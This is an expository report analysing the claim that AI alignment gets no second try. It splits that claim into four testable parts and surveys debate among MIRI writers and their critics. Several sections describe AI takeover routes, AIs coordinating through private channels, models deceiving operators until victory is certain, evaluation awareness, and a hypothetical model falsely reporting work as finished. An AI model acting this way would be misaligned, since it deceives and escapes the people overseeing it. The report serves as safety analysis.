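# Splitting the claim that AI alignment gets no second try into parts that can be tested

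## The claim that alignment must work the first time

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Most researchers in the field work by trial and correction. They train a model, find where it misbehaves, change the training and check again. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task, including science, engineering, persuasion and strategy. Researchers disagree about whether trial and correction can produce an aligned superintelligence.

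Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, argue that on the current path to superintelligence, an AI or a set of AIs would at some point gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it would succeed in disempowering humanity if it tried. If its goals are wrong at that point, they argue, it will try, and the people who might have diagnosed the mistake will be dead or powerless. They conclude that aligning superintelligent AI must succeed on the first try that matters, a claim this report calls the no-retries thesis.

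The argument assumes that an AI with the wrong goals would want to push people aside. MIRI defends that assumption with two older ideas. The first, orthogonality, is that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a very capable AI is not automatically kind. The second, instrumental convergence, is that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. Whatever an AI finally wants, it is more likely to get it if it gains resources, improves itself, and keeps its operators believing it is friendly until it is nearly certain to win.

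### Four statements, 2022 to 2026

The standard wording comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. AGI is AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, posted the list on 5 June 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site that has hosted much of this debate. In the third item, he wrote that humanity must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running an AI at a "dangerous" level of intelligence, because an unaligned AI at that level would kill everyone, leaving no one to try again.

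He explained "dangerous" by example. One case is an AI that can design a working nanotechnological system and has permission to build it. Another lacks permission but can get onto the internet and pay somebody to assemble the ingredients. A third can hack enough machines to build something smarter than itself. A fourth understands people well enough to manipulate anyone it can exchange messages with, and a fifth can improve itself until it can do one of these things.

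Yudkowsky said explicitly that he did not think the problem was unsolvable. He expected that if people could go back four years and start over every time an AI destroyed the world, they would know within a hundred years which ideas worked. With a textbook from a century in the future, he thought, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. People have neither the retries nor the textbook. He accepted that they can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems beforehand, but said that once the stronger ones are running, "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors."

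Yudkowsky set a low bar for success in the list: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." He was not asking for a proof of safety or an AI with perfect human values. He also treated the lack of retries separately from the race between AI developers. In the fourth item he added a deadline, arguing that within two years of the first actor becoming able to destroy the world, five more would be able to do so. He said that either a deadline with unlimited safe retries or a single critical try with unlimited time would be a terrible challenge by historical standards. The no-retries thesis therefore does not depend on time pressure, although time pressure makes the problem harder. MIRI later republished the list with a gentler introduction but kept the main wording of the third item.

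In 2023, Nate Soares, MIRI's president, listed the need to succeed on the first try as the last of three obstacles to alignment. The first two were that research that helps people aim an AI also tends to make it more capable, and that regulators would struggle to tell real solutions from fake ones. Even if humanity overcame both and had a good theory of how artificial minds work, he argued, it would still have to trust that theory the first time an AI was in a position to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and no laboratory can fully reproduce that position. Soares compared this to testing whether Bob would make a safe dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town. The townspeople can still beat him up or take the job away, so his conduct there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

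Soares's other comparison was with Newtonian mechanics. For two centuries it passed every test apart from a few small anomalies, such as a slight error in its prediction of Mercury's orbit, yet it would still misdirect a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. He also called this third worry something of a luxury, because nobody yet had a theory of artificial minds that could explain the laboratory data, let alone one good enough to stake the world on.

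*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares's book for general readers, sums up the thesis in two words, "Before" and "After". Before, they write on page 161, the AI can neither kill everyone nor resist people's attempts to change its goals. After, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Researchers have to develop every alignment method before that change, using what can be called pre-threshold systems, meaning AI systems that could not disempower humanity even if they tried. The methods then have to keep working afterwards. Yudkowsky has since stressed that the change need not be sudden. Even if AI improved smoothly, people would still have to generalise from failures they can observe to one that would kill them.

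The most recent statement dates from 4 May 2026, when Yudkowsky posted *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), which he wrote largely because he thought people kept mishearing the earlier ones. It turns on three historical cases:

- In November 1982 engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the code that pointed the antenna, and so destroyed the channel through which any later fix would have had to come.
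- In the early 1990s NASA lost the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked and built up over eleven months in zero gravity, then exploded when the engine restarted. No test on the ground had reproduced those eleven months.
- France spent the 1930s building the Maginot Line on the lessons of the First World War. Germany came through the Ardennes in 1940, and France did not get to rebuild the line and fight again.

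Yudkowsky argues that the Mars Observer's builders had learned a great deal, but not enough. They had earlier probes, vacuum chambers and exact physical laws to work from, and without these the mission would have failed much sooner. He applies the same standard to AI, asking whether people have learned enough, and calls it a strawman to read him as saying that humanity should learn nothing from earlier systems and work everything out from theory.

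He also rejects the reply that developers get many tries because most individual mistakes are survivable. A shoe company can design a bad shoe and then a better one, but it usually goes bankrupt only once. Similarly, he argues, the alignment project as a whole gets one shot, even though many of its steps can go wrong harmlessly. He thinks it doesn't help to propose that several superintelligences would keep one another in check, because if that scheme fails, everyone is dead and nobody can try another.

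The core of the claim has not changed in four years. In every version, an AI can win once it passes some threshold, people must do their learning before then, and an error after that is final. The difficulty is always in applying what people learned before the threshold to what happens after it.

In 2022 Yudkowsky mostly described the line in terms of what a single system could do, with nanotechnology as the leading example. By 2026 the line depends on how much machine capability exists in the world and whether that capability, in one AI or many, could kill people if it turned on them. This claim is more general, and readers no longer have to believe in nanotechnology to accept it. What has to work the first time has also changed, from "a bunch of key stuff" in 2022, to a theory of cognition in Soares's version, to the entire effort in 2026.

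The importance given to the thesis has changed the most. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that "practically all of the real lethality" came from needing to get things right on the first critical try. Soares put it third of three. In 2026 Yudkowsky presented it as devastating if the reader also accepts a few of the other obstacles to alignment. He mostly relied on the 2022 list to describe those obstacles.

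### What did the 2022 text claim?

The 2026 post reopened an old argument. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, had answered the original list with his own, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He first objected that Yudkowsky "often equivocates" between two claims. Christiano accepted the first, that alignment has to be right on the first critical try, but rejected the second, that people cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then.

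In the same reply he conceded that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He also agreed that the usual feedback would be missing, because companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it until it is too late. But he thought this made the problem vastly harder for institutions and not so much harder for science, because researchers could still build toy models of alignment failures and do ordinary research and development on them.

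Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research, made a milder version of the complaint in a comment on Christiano's reply. He wrote that the "first critical try" framing "downplays the importance of trial-and-error with non-critical tries." For instance, AI systems might start to deceive people before they were good at it, which would give researchers some chances to iterate.

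Four years later Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, collected these remarks and two others in a comment under *Irretrievability*. He thought all of them strawman the core of the post to some degree, though some make valid points. Another commenter gave the clearest defence, arguing that Yudkowsky had always asked whether people would learn *enough* before the critical try, while his critics kept answering as if he had asked whether they would learn *anything*. If Alice wonders whether she will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, Bob does not help by telling her that she underrates how revenue pays rent.

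That defence has an obvious gap, because Christiano and Marks were responding to the 2022 list and could not have misread a post from 2026. One commenter in the same thread checked the old wording and found that the third item does grant that people can gather information from weaker systems. But it does not say that the information will help anyone align a lethal one, and the commenter found the later items on that question "extremely negative." The commenter rated Christiano's paraphrase 25% strawman, a "mild exaggeration", and Marks's 0%, or accurate. A remark by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, that people do still learn from non-existential failures, also got 0%, because he had offered it as a clarification and not as a summary of Yudkowsky.

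The later items support this. Yudkowsky argued in item 10 that developers must do their alignment training on systems too weak to be dangerous, and that the results must then hold under very different conditions. He warned in item 12 that problems may stay hidden at safe capability levels or return after a first patch.

Item 13 roughly estimates how many of the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear only after AI systems have begun to hide things. One alignment problem is that an AI may behave well on purpose to deceive its operators. Knowing nothing else, one might guess that this problem is about the median in order of appearance, which would put around half of the problems after it. Christiano answered that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance, and that the count hardly changes the odds. In his view, if they fail to solve deception, they die anyway, and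 if they solve it, they can go on to examine the rest.

Even here, Yudkowsky allowed in item 13 that researchers could still learn something by provoking later problems early and observing them. This would help to the extent that they foresaw all the dangerous problems, reproduced them, and found solutions that still held later, which he thought sounded hard.

Habryka is right that Christiano's charge fails as worded, but a similar charge survives. Practice can make an attempt less dangerous even if nobody can repeat it. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the 2026 post, distinguishes critical tries from first tries. A *critical try* is one whose failure is unacceptable and, in this debate, leaves no chance to try again. A *first try* is one that differs from all earlier attempts in ways that affect the outcome, which is a matter of degree. The first rocket into orbit was very much a first try.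 Sending new astronauts to the space station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip safely is hardly one, although a failure would still kill the crew.

Yudkowsky's 2022 claim that practically all of the lethality came from the first critical try requires both properties, and the finality of failure supplies only one of them. The other depends on how different the critical case will be from earlier ones, which items 10 to 14 address. A reader who accepts the first point can easily assume that the second has also been established.

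The 2026 post does not close the gap either. Yudkowsky asserts that the jump from today's AI to empowered superintelligence is far larger than the jump from NASA's test chambers to space, and describes the contrary view as too stupid to say aloud. He may be right about the size of the jump, and he gives some reasons, chiefly that developers understand AI cognition far less well than NASA understood space, and that an AI able to win knows that its situation has changed. But the lost probes and the lost war show only that good preparation can fall short, not how far short it will fall for AI.

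Marks said roughly this when he restated his position in the thread. He thinks that each level of AI capability carries some probability of a catastrophe with no recovery, and is happy to rephrase that as "There will be critical tries." He also thinks that work with weaker systems can lower the probability substantially. That work includes alignment research, hardening the world against attack, and using the weaker AIs for useful labour. How much it achieves depends on how long people have, how well they use the time, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. He concluded that he and Yudkowsky disagree about quantities, and that the new post had not changed his mind. Habryka thought the post had a practical use, because if Yudkowsky ever did go from arguing "one critical try" to arguing "nothing to learn", people could now quote his own denial back to him.

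Yudkowsky, Christiano and Marks could all agree that "we get one critical try" and still disagree about most of what it implies, which is a good reason to stop arguing over the sentence. If researchers learn to detect and fix deception in today's models, the result is evidence about how much carries over to stronger models, but not about whether a later failure would be final. Proof that people could never recover from an AI takeover would not show that they will be unprepared when the dangerous moment comes. Christiano's worry about institutions is separate from both questions, since researchers could learn everything they need from weak systems and companies could still ignore them.

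## Splitting the claim into four parts

The no-retries thesis contains four claims, and each calls for different evidence:

- *The threshold claim.* If developers keep making AI more capable, an AI or a set of AIs will at some level of capability gain a decisive strategic advantage.
- *The irreversibility claim.* If an AI or a set of AIs with that advantage uses it against people, they will never regain control or get another attempt at alignment.
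- *The transfer claim.* What developers learn from pre-threshold systems will not be enough to make the first critical try succeed.
- *The warning claim.* Before the threshold, either no clear warning will come, or the warnings that do come will not produce a response large enough to matter.

If the threshold and irreversibility claims are both true, a critical try lies ahead, and "we only get one shot" strictly means only that. Under the transfer claim, people will fail if they make the attempt with what they know by then, and under the warning claim, they will make it anyway. The bleak conclusion needs all four claims, because if any one is false, people have a way to survive.

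The irreversibility claim covers only some failures of alignment. *Resources for Chapter 10*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, defines the alignment of superintelligence as getting useful work from it "reliably and without causing a catastrophe." A superintelligence that did nothing useful and hurt nobody would fail that test, but its makers could try again. A commenter under *Irretrievability* similarly argued that failure is survivable if misaligned AIs mostly game their scores or flail about and do not scheme for power. The four claims assume, as MIRI does, that a capable AI with the wrong goals would scheme, so evidence against that assumption weakens the whole argument.

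### Four worlds, each with one false claim

The claims are separate if each could be false while the other three were true.

Suppose that only the threshold claim is false, so that no AI or group of AIs ever becomes able to take control. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) describes how this might happen if power, including power exercised through AI, stays spread among many actors and defensive technology keeps improving. He thinks people should aim for this with single AIs, and that it is harder with groups of them. He develops this difference into four kinds of decisive strategic advantage. In this world the other three claims are still true, but two of them are only hypothetical. A takeover would be final, and developers' methods would fail on any AI capable of one. Governments do ignore every alarm, but people survive because the defences hold.

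If the irreversibility claim is the only false one, AIs take control and later lose it. They might come into conflict with one another, or depend on power stations and chip factories that they cannot run without people. The survivors then get a second attempt, after terrible losses. The AI's failure would not be enough to guarantee that attempt because, as one commenter under *Irretrievability* noted, a virus designed by an AI could wipe people out even if the AI could not then keep itself running.

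If only the transfer claim is false, the critical try still comes and nobody has heeded any warning, but the AI turns out to be aligned. Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example of people getting something complicated right the first time, after practising in lower-stakes settings that were similar enough. He also raises the possibility that developers might not need to be good at this, because ordinary training may not produce AIs that scheme. In that case, developers would have been safe all along, even though the risk they took was appalling given what they knew.

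If the warning claim is the only false one, some AI does enough visible damage to frighten governments into halting development before the threshold. If developers had crossed it, their methods would still have failed and the failure would still have been final.

All four worlds are coherent, so the claims are logically separate, but they are not statistically independent. A government that took a warning seriously would probably also pay for more research, which would improve the odds of a later critical try. So nobody can estimate the four probabilities separately and multiply them.

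### Earlier splits

Carlsmith had already separated three ideas that people often conflate when they talk about a first critical try: that people must get it right, that they cannot learn from failure, and that they cannot learn *enough* from similar attempts with lower stakes. He thinks the third is the central worry.

The other two ideas apply to almost anything. The lack of a second chance makes failure worse, but we need other evidence to judge how likely failure is. Somebody who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try with respect to deadly poison, and would learn nothing from a failure, but the water is almost certainly fine. Similarly, a small experiment near a supervolcano could conceivably set off an eruption that ends the human race, and nobody would learn from the mistake, but this is no reason to worry if the evidence indicates that an eruption is extremely unlikely.

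Carlsmith's point about low-stakes learning matches the transfer claim almost word for word. His "must get it right" covers both the threshold and irreversibility claims, because he ties the first critical try to the moment when AIs gain a decisive strategic advantage. From then on, people's survival depends on what the AIs want, and no longer on what the AIs are unable to do. Nothing in his list corresponds to the warning claim.

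A reader came closer to it in a comment under Carlsmith's post, which gave a first critical try four properties: people can set off some novel process, they are unlikely to stop it once it starts, doom becomes much more likely if it goes badly, and there is a significant chance that it will. The reader chose "unlikely to stop it" to cover both people who can't stop the process and people who won't. The reader likewise said that in some cases people could learn enough from safer settings but won't without a huge effort.

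If developers could have learned enough but never did the work, the result could count toward both the transfer claim and the warning claim. To avoid this double counting, the transfer claim should assume that developers make roughly the effort they make now. The warning claim should cover whether anything would make them try harder, or stop.

Kokotajlo's distinction between critical tries and first tries, from the thread under *Irretrievability*, divides the thesis in two. Whether a try is critical depends on the threshold and irreversibility claims. How far it is a first try depends on how much it differs from everything that came before, and this is where the transfer claim gets its force. Kokotajlo's comment lists several differences that he expects:

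- The AI may have a new architecture or a new training process. Developers tend to test many small improvements separately and then combine them in one large model.
- The AI may be smart enough to tell a real research programme from a mock-up, and so behave differently in each. Kokotajlo compares this to spacecraft software with a variable that reads 1 in every test and 0 only when astronauts are aboard, and that affects other computations in ways the engineers cannot inspect.
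- Even an AI with no plan to deceive anyone may change its mind. Once it is making discoveries by the hour and arguing about strategy and philosophy with copies of itself, the beliefs that kept it obedient may not last.

His version is useful in practice because it suggests two ways to make an attempt safer. Large, realistic tests make it less of a first try, if developers can keep the AI from recognising them as tests. Monitoring, layers of backup and even paying AIs to cooperate make it less critical. The thesis allows for more than one first critical try, and Kokotajlo expects several, because each generation of AI would help build the next and an aligned generation could still produce a misaligned successor.

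Another LessWrong commenter read Yudkowsky and Soares's book as a list of three obstacles. The first is that no alignment plan works even on paper. The second is that even if one did, people would fail to carry it out on the first critical try, however careful they were. The third is that they won't be careful, because they are racing one another. The second obstacle corresponds to the transfer claim. The third only partly overlaps with the warning claim, since a race can make people careless even after they have taken a warning seriously.

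Any one of the three obstacles on the commenter's list is enough for disaster, so people have to overcome them all, whereas they have a way to avoid disaster if even one of the four claims is false. The two lists are compatible because the commenter's assumes that the threshold and irreversibility claims are true. For example, a missing plan would not be fatal if no AI could ever take over.

### First try or last try?

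Critics also object to the word "first". Developers have already built fairly general AI systems that could not overthrow humanity, and they will probably build many more before they build one that can. If "first try" only means the last system people build before they lose control, then "last try" would be a better name. Calling it the first suggests a lack of experience that may not exist. The critics add that if earlier AIs do much of the research, it may not even be humanity's try. A commenter under *Irretrievability* raised a similar problem: if deflecting a small asteroid counts as a first try at deflecting a large one, then GPT-2, a language model from 2019, might as well have been humanity's first try at surviving AI.

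The critics are right that a system's place in the sequence does not make it a first try in Kokotajlo's sense. The hundredth general AI could be very much a first try if it were the first one able to win and knew it, or hardly a first try at all if it differed little from the ninety-ninth. Another commenter illustrated this with a series of asteroids. People spot the first one ten years ahead and can stop it with nuclear weapons. They spot a similar one only six months ahead. The third is too big for all the nuclear weapons in the world to stop. Practice helps with the later asteroids, but each still poses a new problem. Anyone who says AI will be like this has to show what the new problem is.

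There is also some doubt about which event counts as the try. One participant in the thread named three candidates: the whole project of handing safety research over to AIs, the first moment when AIs could take over if they all conspired, and the superintelligence that those AIs eventually build. The threshold claim refers to the second of these, which may come well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

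### Three ways to confuse the claims

Defining the threshold by decisive strategic advantage leaves whether people could take control back as a separate question, as long as "disempowering humanity" means taking control for any length of time. In 2022, Yudkowsky instead built fatal failure into the meaning of a "dangerous" level of intelligence. That makes the irreversibility claim true by definition, so nobody has to investigate it, and a critic who thinks people could recover from a takeover has to deny that the threshold exists.

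One commenter on *Irretrievability* argued that extinction is always irreversible, so calling AI a "one-shot" extinction problem adds nothing to calling it an extinction problem. Someone replied that a critical try is different from a time limit. People who can send several missions to intercept an asteroid can learn from each miss until they run out of time. But if their only defence is a shield close to Earth, they find out whether it works when the asteroid arrives, and that attempt uses up the chance to make another. The person replying said launching a superintelligence is like using the shield, because a superintelligence could stop people from launching a second one.

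Critics who refute the claim that nothing is learned from weaker systems have not refuted Yudkowsky, who claims that not enough is learned. Proponents can make the opposite error by showing that the lessons are incomplete and then concluding that they are insufficient. All preparation is incomplete, but it can still be enough, as NASA's was for the moon landing though not for Mars Observer.

Earlier work matters here only if it taught people about the thing that eventually goes wrong. One commenter gave an example where it would not. Suppose physicists fear that a bomb of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, and then one a fifth as powerful, would teach them plenty about bombs but very little about that danger. A proponent of the transfer claim has to show that alignment resembles this case, while a critic has to explain how the small tests make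 the big one safer.

Yudkowsky uses the Maginot Line to criticize another inference people make, that the whole project allows retries because many small failures are survivable. France began building the forts in 1929 and gave them underground railways and air conditioning. The high command left a gap at the Ardennes forest because it thought a German army would need at least three days to get through, and more probably a week, which would give French troops time to reach the spot. The commanders ignored war games suggesting that the Germans might manage it. In May 1940 the Germans cleared a way through quickly while their aircraft kept the French bombers off.

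Yudkowsky then imagines an official in 1929 who scoffs at the idea that France has only one try at the next war. The official points out that French soldiers will fight German soldiers many times, and that France will not fall when one French soldier dies. But France could still lose the war only once. Yudkowsky calls the official's reasoning a fallacy of composition, which means wrongly assuming that what is true of the parts is true of the whole. An AI company that has caught and corrected a hundred misbehaving models makes the same mistake if it concludes that it could also correct an AI with a decisive strategic advantage.

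Commenters disputed the history. One of them, drawing on the historian Bret Devereaux among others, argued that French planners wanted the Line to force Germany into a single decisive battle, preferably in Belgium, and so spare France another four years of trenches. On this account, the Line worked as intended, but the French field army lost the battle. The planners had also underestimated the stakes, because they expected a defeated France to lose money and colonies, as it might have done in the previous war, and did not foresee the lasting occupation of Paris. Another commenter observed that Germany also had only one try and succeeded.

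The reasoning is fallacious whichever history is right, but these corrections make the example a poor guide to the odds. One side often wins a war on its only attempt, so having a single try does not by itself make failure likely. France was also liberated in 1944 because it had allies Germany had not conquered. Humanity would have no such allies after losing to AI, which is a reason to take the irreversibility claim seriously regardless of the official's mistake about soldiers.

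### Which of the claims does MIRI make?

MIRI's writers assert the threshold and irreversibility claims outright. Both appear in the third item of *AGI Ruin* and in the book's division into Before and After.

They also assert the transfer claim, but not as part of what "one shot" means. A commenter under *Irretrievability* asked whether superintelligence differs from asteroid deflection because evidence gathered before the critical try is worth very little. The answer was an emphatic no, with the explanation that the Maginot Line differs from policing a city because the country falls if the Line fails. The commenter then concluded that "oneshotness" was the simpler idea of a critical try, and that the post's case against relying on what people can learn beforehand was a separate argument. The same distinction separates the first two claims from the third.

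The warning claim is largely a reconstruction by readers. The third item of *AGI Ruin* does not mention warnings. Yudkowsky came closer to the claim in 2026, when he wrote that the people who become chief executives of AI companies are those who do not understand how far the task exceeds their skill. He also cited the war games that French commanders had ignored. But he was describing how particular leaders respond to danger, and did not claim that no warning will come or that every government would ignore one. MIRI campaigns for an international agreement to restrain AI, which would make little sense if its writers were certain that nobody would ever respond. A strong government reaction to an AI disaster would therefore refute the four-part argument without contradicting much that MIRI has said.

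### The form of a prediction

None of the four claims is directly about today's AI, so testing them requires deriving predictions about systems that exist. A usable prediction specifies the system, what to measure, what the claim's proponents and their strongest rivals each expect, and which results would count against each side. The system need not be an AI, and for the warning claim it will usually be a company or a government.

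Both sides should state their predictions before anyone sees the result, and those predictions have to differ. Many striking findings don't meet the second condition. For example, Yudkowsky expects deception and Marks allows for it, so catching a model deceiving its users would not by itself favour either of them.

They differ more over what happens after researchers fix the problem. Yudkowsky warns that problems may return after a first patch, which gives a prediction for the transfer claim. Suppose that in 20% of tasks a model falsely reports that it has finished its work, and researchers find a training method that cuts this to 2%. The researchers then apply the method, unchanged, to the next, more capable model. They also keep a copy of the new model without the fix, and this copy makes false reports in 20% of tasks too.

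| Part of the prediction | The invented case |
|---|---|
| System | Two copies of the new model, one with the frozen fix and one without |
| Observable | The share of tasks that each copy falsely reports as finished, in settings it does not recognise as tests |
| What proponents expect | The rate with the fix climbs back towards 20%, and climbs further with each new generation |
| What rivals expect | The rate stays near 2%, or rises only in ways that researchers foresaw and can correct beforehand |
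| Evidence against the transfer claim | The rate stays near 2% over several generations, including some large jumps in capability |
| Evidence against the rival view | The fix fails repeatedly, and researchers do not see the failures coming |

Without an unfixed copy for comparison, a low rate might mean only that the new model never had the problem. The disguised settings guard against evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that reports honestly only when it detects signs of a test could score 2% even if the fix did nothing.

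If the rate stays at 2%, a proponent might reply that the model has merely become better at hiding. That could be true, but it supports the proponent's case only if they said beforehand what sign of hiding researchers should look for. Rivals face a similar temptation when a fix fails, because they can always say a slightly different one would have worked. A rate of 9% would support neither side unless both had agreed on a threshold in advance.

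## Is there a critical capability threshold?

The threshold claim is only that AI will at some point gain a decisive strategic advantage. People arguing about it often add that AI will cross the threshold abruptly and that nobody will be able to tell when it does.

The no-retries thesis depends only on the threshold existing. An AI that reached it by small steps over ten years would be just as able to kill everyone as one that reached it overnight. An abrupt crossing would strengthen the thesis, because there would be no systems just short of the threshold, whose failures would probably teach people the most. Difficulty detecting the threshold would also strengthen it. Developers who didn't know that their next model could cross the threshold would make the critical try with ordinary care, when they might otherwise have stopped or spent a year checking the model.

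Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open. One is whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The answer depends on how many AIs try and what opposition they face.

### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* separates four positions from which AIs could take over. An AI agent has a *unilateral* advantage if it could take over without help from any other. Carlsmith roughly counts copies of a model as one agent if they share a history and work towards the same outcomes. A million copies of one system could therefore be one agent, while two similar models from rival companies would be two. To prevent a unilateral advantage, people would have to keep the rest of the world strong compared with each AI. That becomes harder if an AI can copy or improve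 itself quickly, or starts well ahead of its competitors.

A set of AIs has a *coordination* advantage if they could take over together and are able to coordinate. This is harder to prevent, because the obvious defence against one powerful AI is another. A company may need a superintelligent system to protect its network from a superintelligent hacker, and an army may need its own AI to face another army's. If only agents B, C and D can contain agent A, the four together may be able to overpower everyone else.

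Carlsmith sees two ways to avoid this. People can rely less on AI agents for protection and more on AI tools that do not pursue goals, or on ordinary technology whose properties they can verify. They can also deny the agents private channels for planning together. He thinks blocking coordination could be an important defence against AIs somewhat above human level, but would be difficult with far more intelligent ones.

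AIs could also take over without coordinating. They have a *short-term correlation* advantage if people would lose control when enough AIs independently tried to seize power within, say, a few days. Stopping the AIs from communicating would not prevent this. A war, a natural disaster or the sight of one AI trying could make a power grab more attractive to many AIs at once. Without such a trigger, it would be a strange coincidence if they all acted at the same instant.

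With a *long-term correlation* advantage, people would lose control even if the attempts were spread over a long period. This would be a worse position, because a looser pattern of failures would be enough for disaster. But it is easier to avoid, because people have more time to respond. If one AI escapes onto servers in one country and another does the same elsewhere six months later, people may have dealt with the first escape by then.

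A commenter under Carlsmith's post thought that the most likely near-term failure would not start with any of these. Humans might gradually lose meaningful control to more capable AI before some set of AIs gained the advantage, so the failure would not require crossing the threshold first.

All four definitions compare AIs with the world, so the threshold is not a fixed level of intelligence. If engineers repair the weaknesses that a model would have exploited, the model may fall back below the threshold. If governments put AI in charge of weapons and power grids, the same model may rise above it without improving. Carlsmith compares this to how people already stand in relation to one another. Nobody could take over the world alone, but some groups may already be able to take over their own countries if all their members joined in. He asks how much our comfort with this depends on their good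 intentions, and how much on other things that might not hold for AI.

The threshold is also blurred. Any takeover attempt has some probability of success, and that probability might rise with each model in a series, so the advantage might not begin at any particular model.

Some prominent critics of the thesis accept that AI could reach at least one of these positions. Christiano conceded this in 2022, and Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, came close to conceding it in the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He expects that, on the current trajectory, people will depend on a variety of AI models throughout their infrastructure. He agrees that these models could do almost unlimited damage, quite possibly up to extinction, if they all suddenly acted maliciously at once. This scenario is close to a short-term correlation advantage, although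 Barak doubts it makes sense to treat the models as a single entity.

In *More Was Possible*, her review of the book for Asterisk, Clara Collier objects that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a single superintelligent AI that other systems cannot monitor or counter. This objection counts against a unilateral advantage but much less against the other three kinds, and the book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, explicitly covers sets of superintelligences as well as single ones. To deny that any threshold exists, a critic has to argue that people can prevent all four kinds of advantage while AI keeps improving, which is much harder than arguing against one all-powerful machine.

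### The continuum objection

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, ask in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* what reason there is to expect a sharp line between Before and After. They point out that engineers made cars and planes safer by building successive versions, watching what went wrong and adjusting. They argue that developers should be able to do the same with AI, unless it passes instantly from being too weak to resist control to being strong enough to destroy humanity.

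They offer Microsoft as an intermediate case. Nobody could easily shut it down or control it like a simple tool, but it could not easily take over the world either. They expect AIs to enter the same middle ground, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people to be able to observe and correct problems there. They think the same would be true of a programme to engineer smarter humans over many generations. The engineered humans might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but people would have seen many intermediate stages first.

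Barnett and colleagues also cite the history of OpenAI's models, which became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They think this happened because OpenAI released models, saw problems and patched them, without finding a general solution to alignment.

This is an objection to abruptness. Barnett and colleagues still assume there is a threshold, since their continuum runs from powerless agents to agents that "can easily take over the world." Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered a related point with a story about people who try to enslave young dragons. It would hardly matter whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly, because the adults would join together and kill their masters. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether slower growth would make them safer.

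In the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky argued that however smoothly AI improves, what people learn must still hold at the point where "failure kills the observer." A commenter replied that conditions before and after that point might still be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. That objection belongs under the transfer claim. Yudkowsky's argument succeeds on the threshold question, because a mostly smooth process can still end fatally.

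A commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a post that collects critics' complaints about the missing jump, gave the space shuttle Challenger as a real example of this. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself explosively fast.) Seals in one of the shuttle's booster rockets had grown too cold to hold back hot gas. A gradual change in temperature can make a seal fail abruptly. The case also gives the other side some support, because engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights that landed safely. Those intermediate stages contained the relevant evidence, but the people in charge launched anyway.

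The Microsoft example has a different weakness. Microsoft has spent decades in the middle of the continuum, and it acts through employees who would refuse to help it wipe out humanity. An AI might pass through the same range in months, and would not need employees in the same way. A continuum has no gaps, but an AI could still cross it quickly. Barnett and colleagues' argument works only if AIs remain dangerous but beatable for longer than it takes people to notice, understand and fix a problem.

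The philosopher William MacAskill, whom the same post quotes, accepts that AI might go from automating AI research to true superintelligence in months or years. He contrasts this with the "days or seconds" that Yudkowsky once entertained, and thinks the intermediate systems could do a great deal of alignment work on their successors. Whether they could depends on which abilities arrive first. *Continuity Assumptions* describes the hopeful order, in which a system becomes mildly superhuman in some useful field while it is still bad at planning how to kill everyone. Continuous progress guarantees intermediate systems, but they could be dangerous before they are useful.

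A change in how people deploy AI can also produce a jump, even if the model has barely changed. One commenter imagined developers giving an existing language model a long-term memory and running it in a constant loop. The model would be no smarter the next day, but it might have begun to pursue goals. Another commenter replied that the thesis requires such a jump to be highly probable, not just possible. This overstates what the thesis requires, since a fatal threshold can exist without a jump, but it is a fair objection to anyone who uses the jump to argue that doom is nearly certain.

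A gradual crossing should also produce some failed attempts. A participant in the discussion of Barak's post pointed out that an AI with a 10% chance of winning might try anyway if it expected stronger AIs to replace it soon. If AIs instead wait until they are nearly certain to win, their capabilities could rise through the whole middle range without people seeing an attempt.

### Are the capability curves smooth?

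Capability measurements can test whether AI advances abruptly. If it advances in leaps, new models should often score far above the trend set by earlier models, and on several measures at once. If it advances gradually, new scores should fall near the trend, even if the trend gets steeper. Neither result would be evidence against a threshold, because both sides of this argument expect one.

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for each AI relating task length to the AI's probability of completing the task. The AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted probability is one half. An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours,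 however long the AI itself spends on them.

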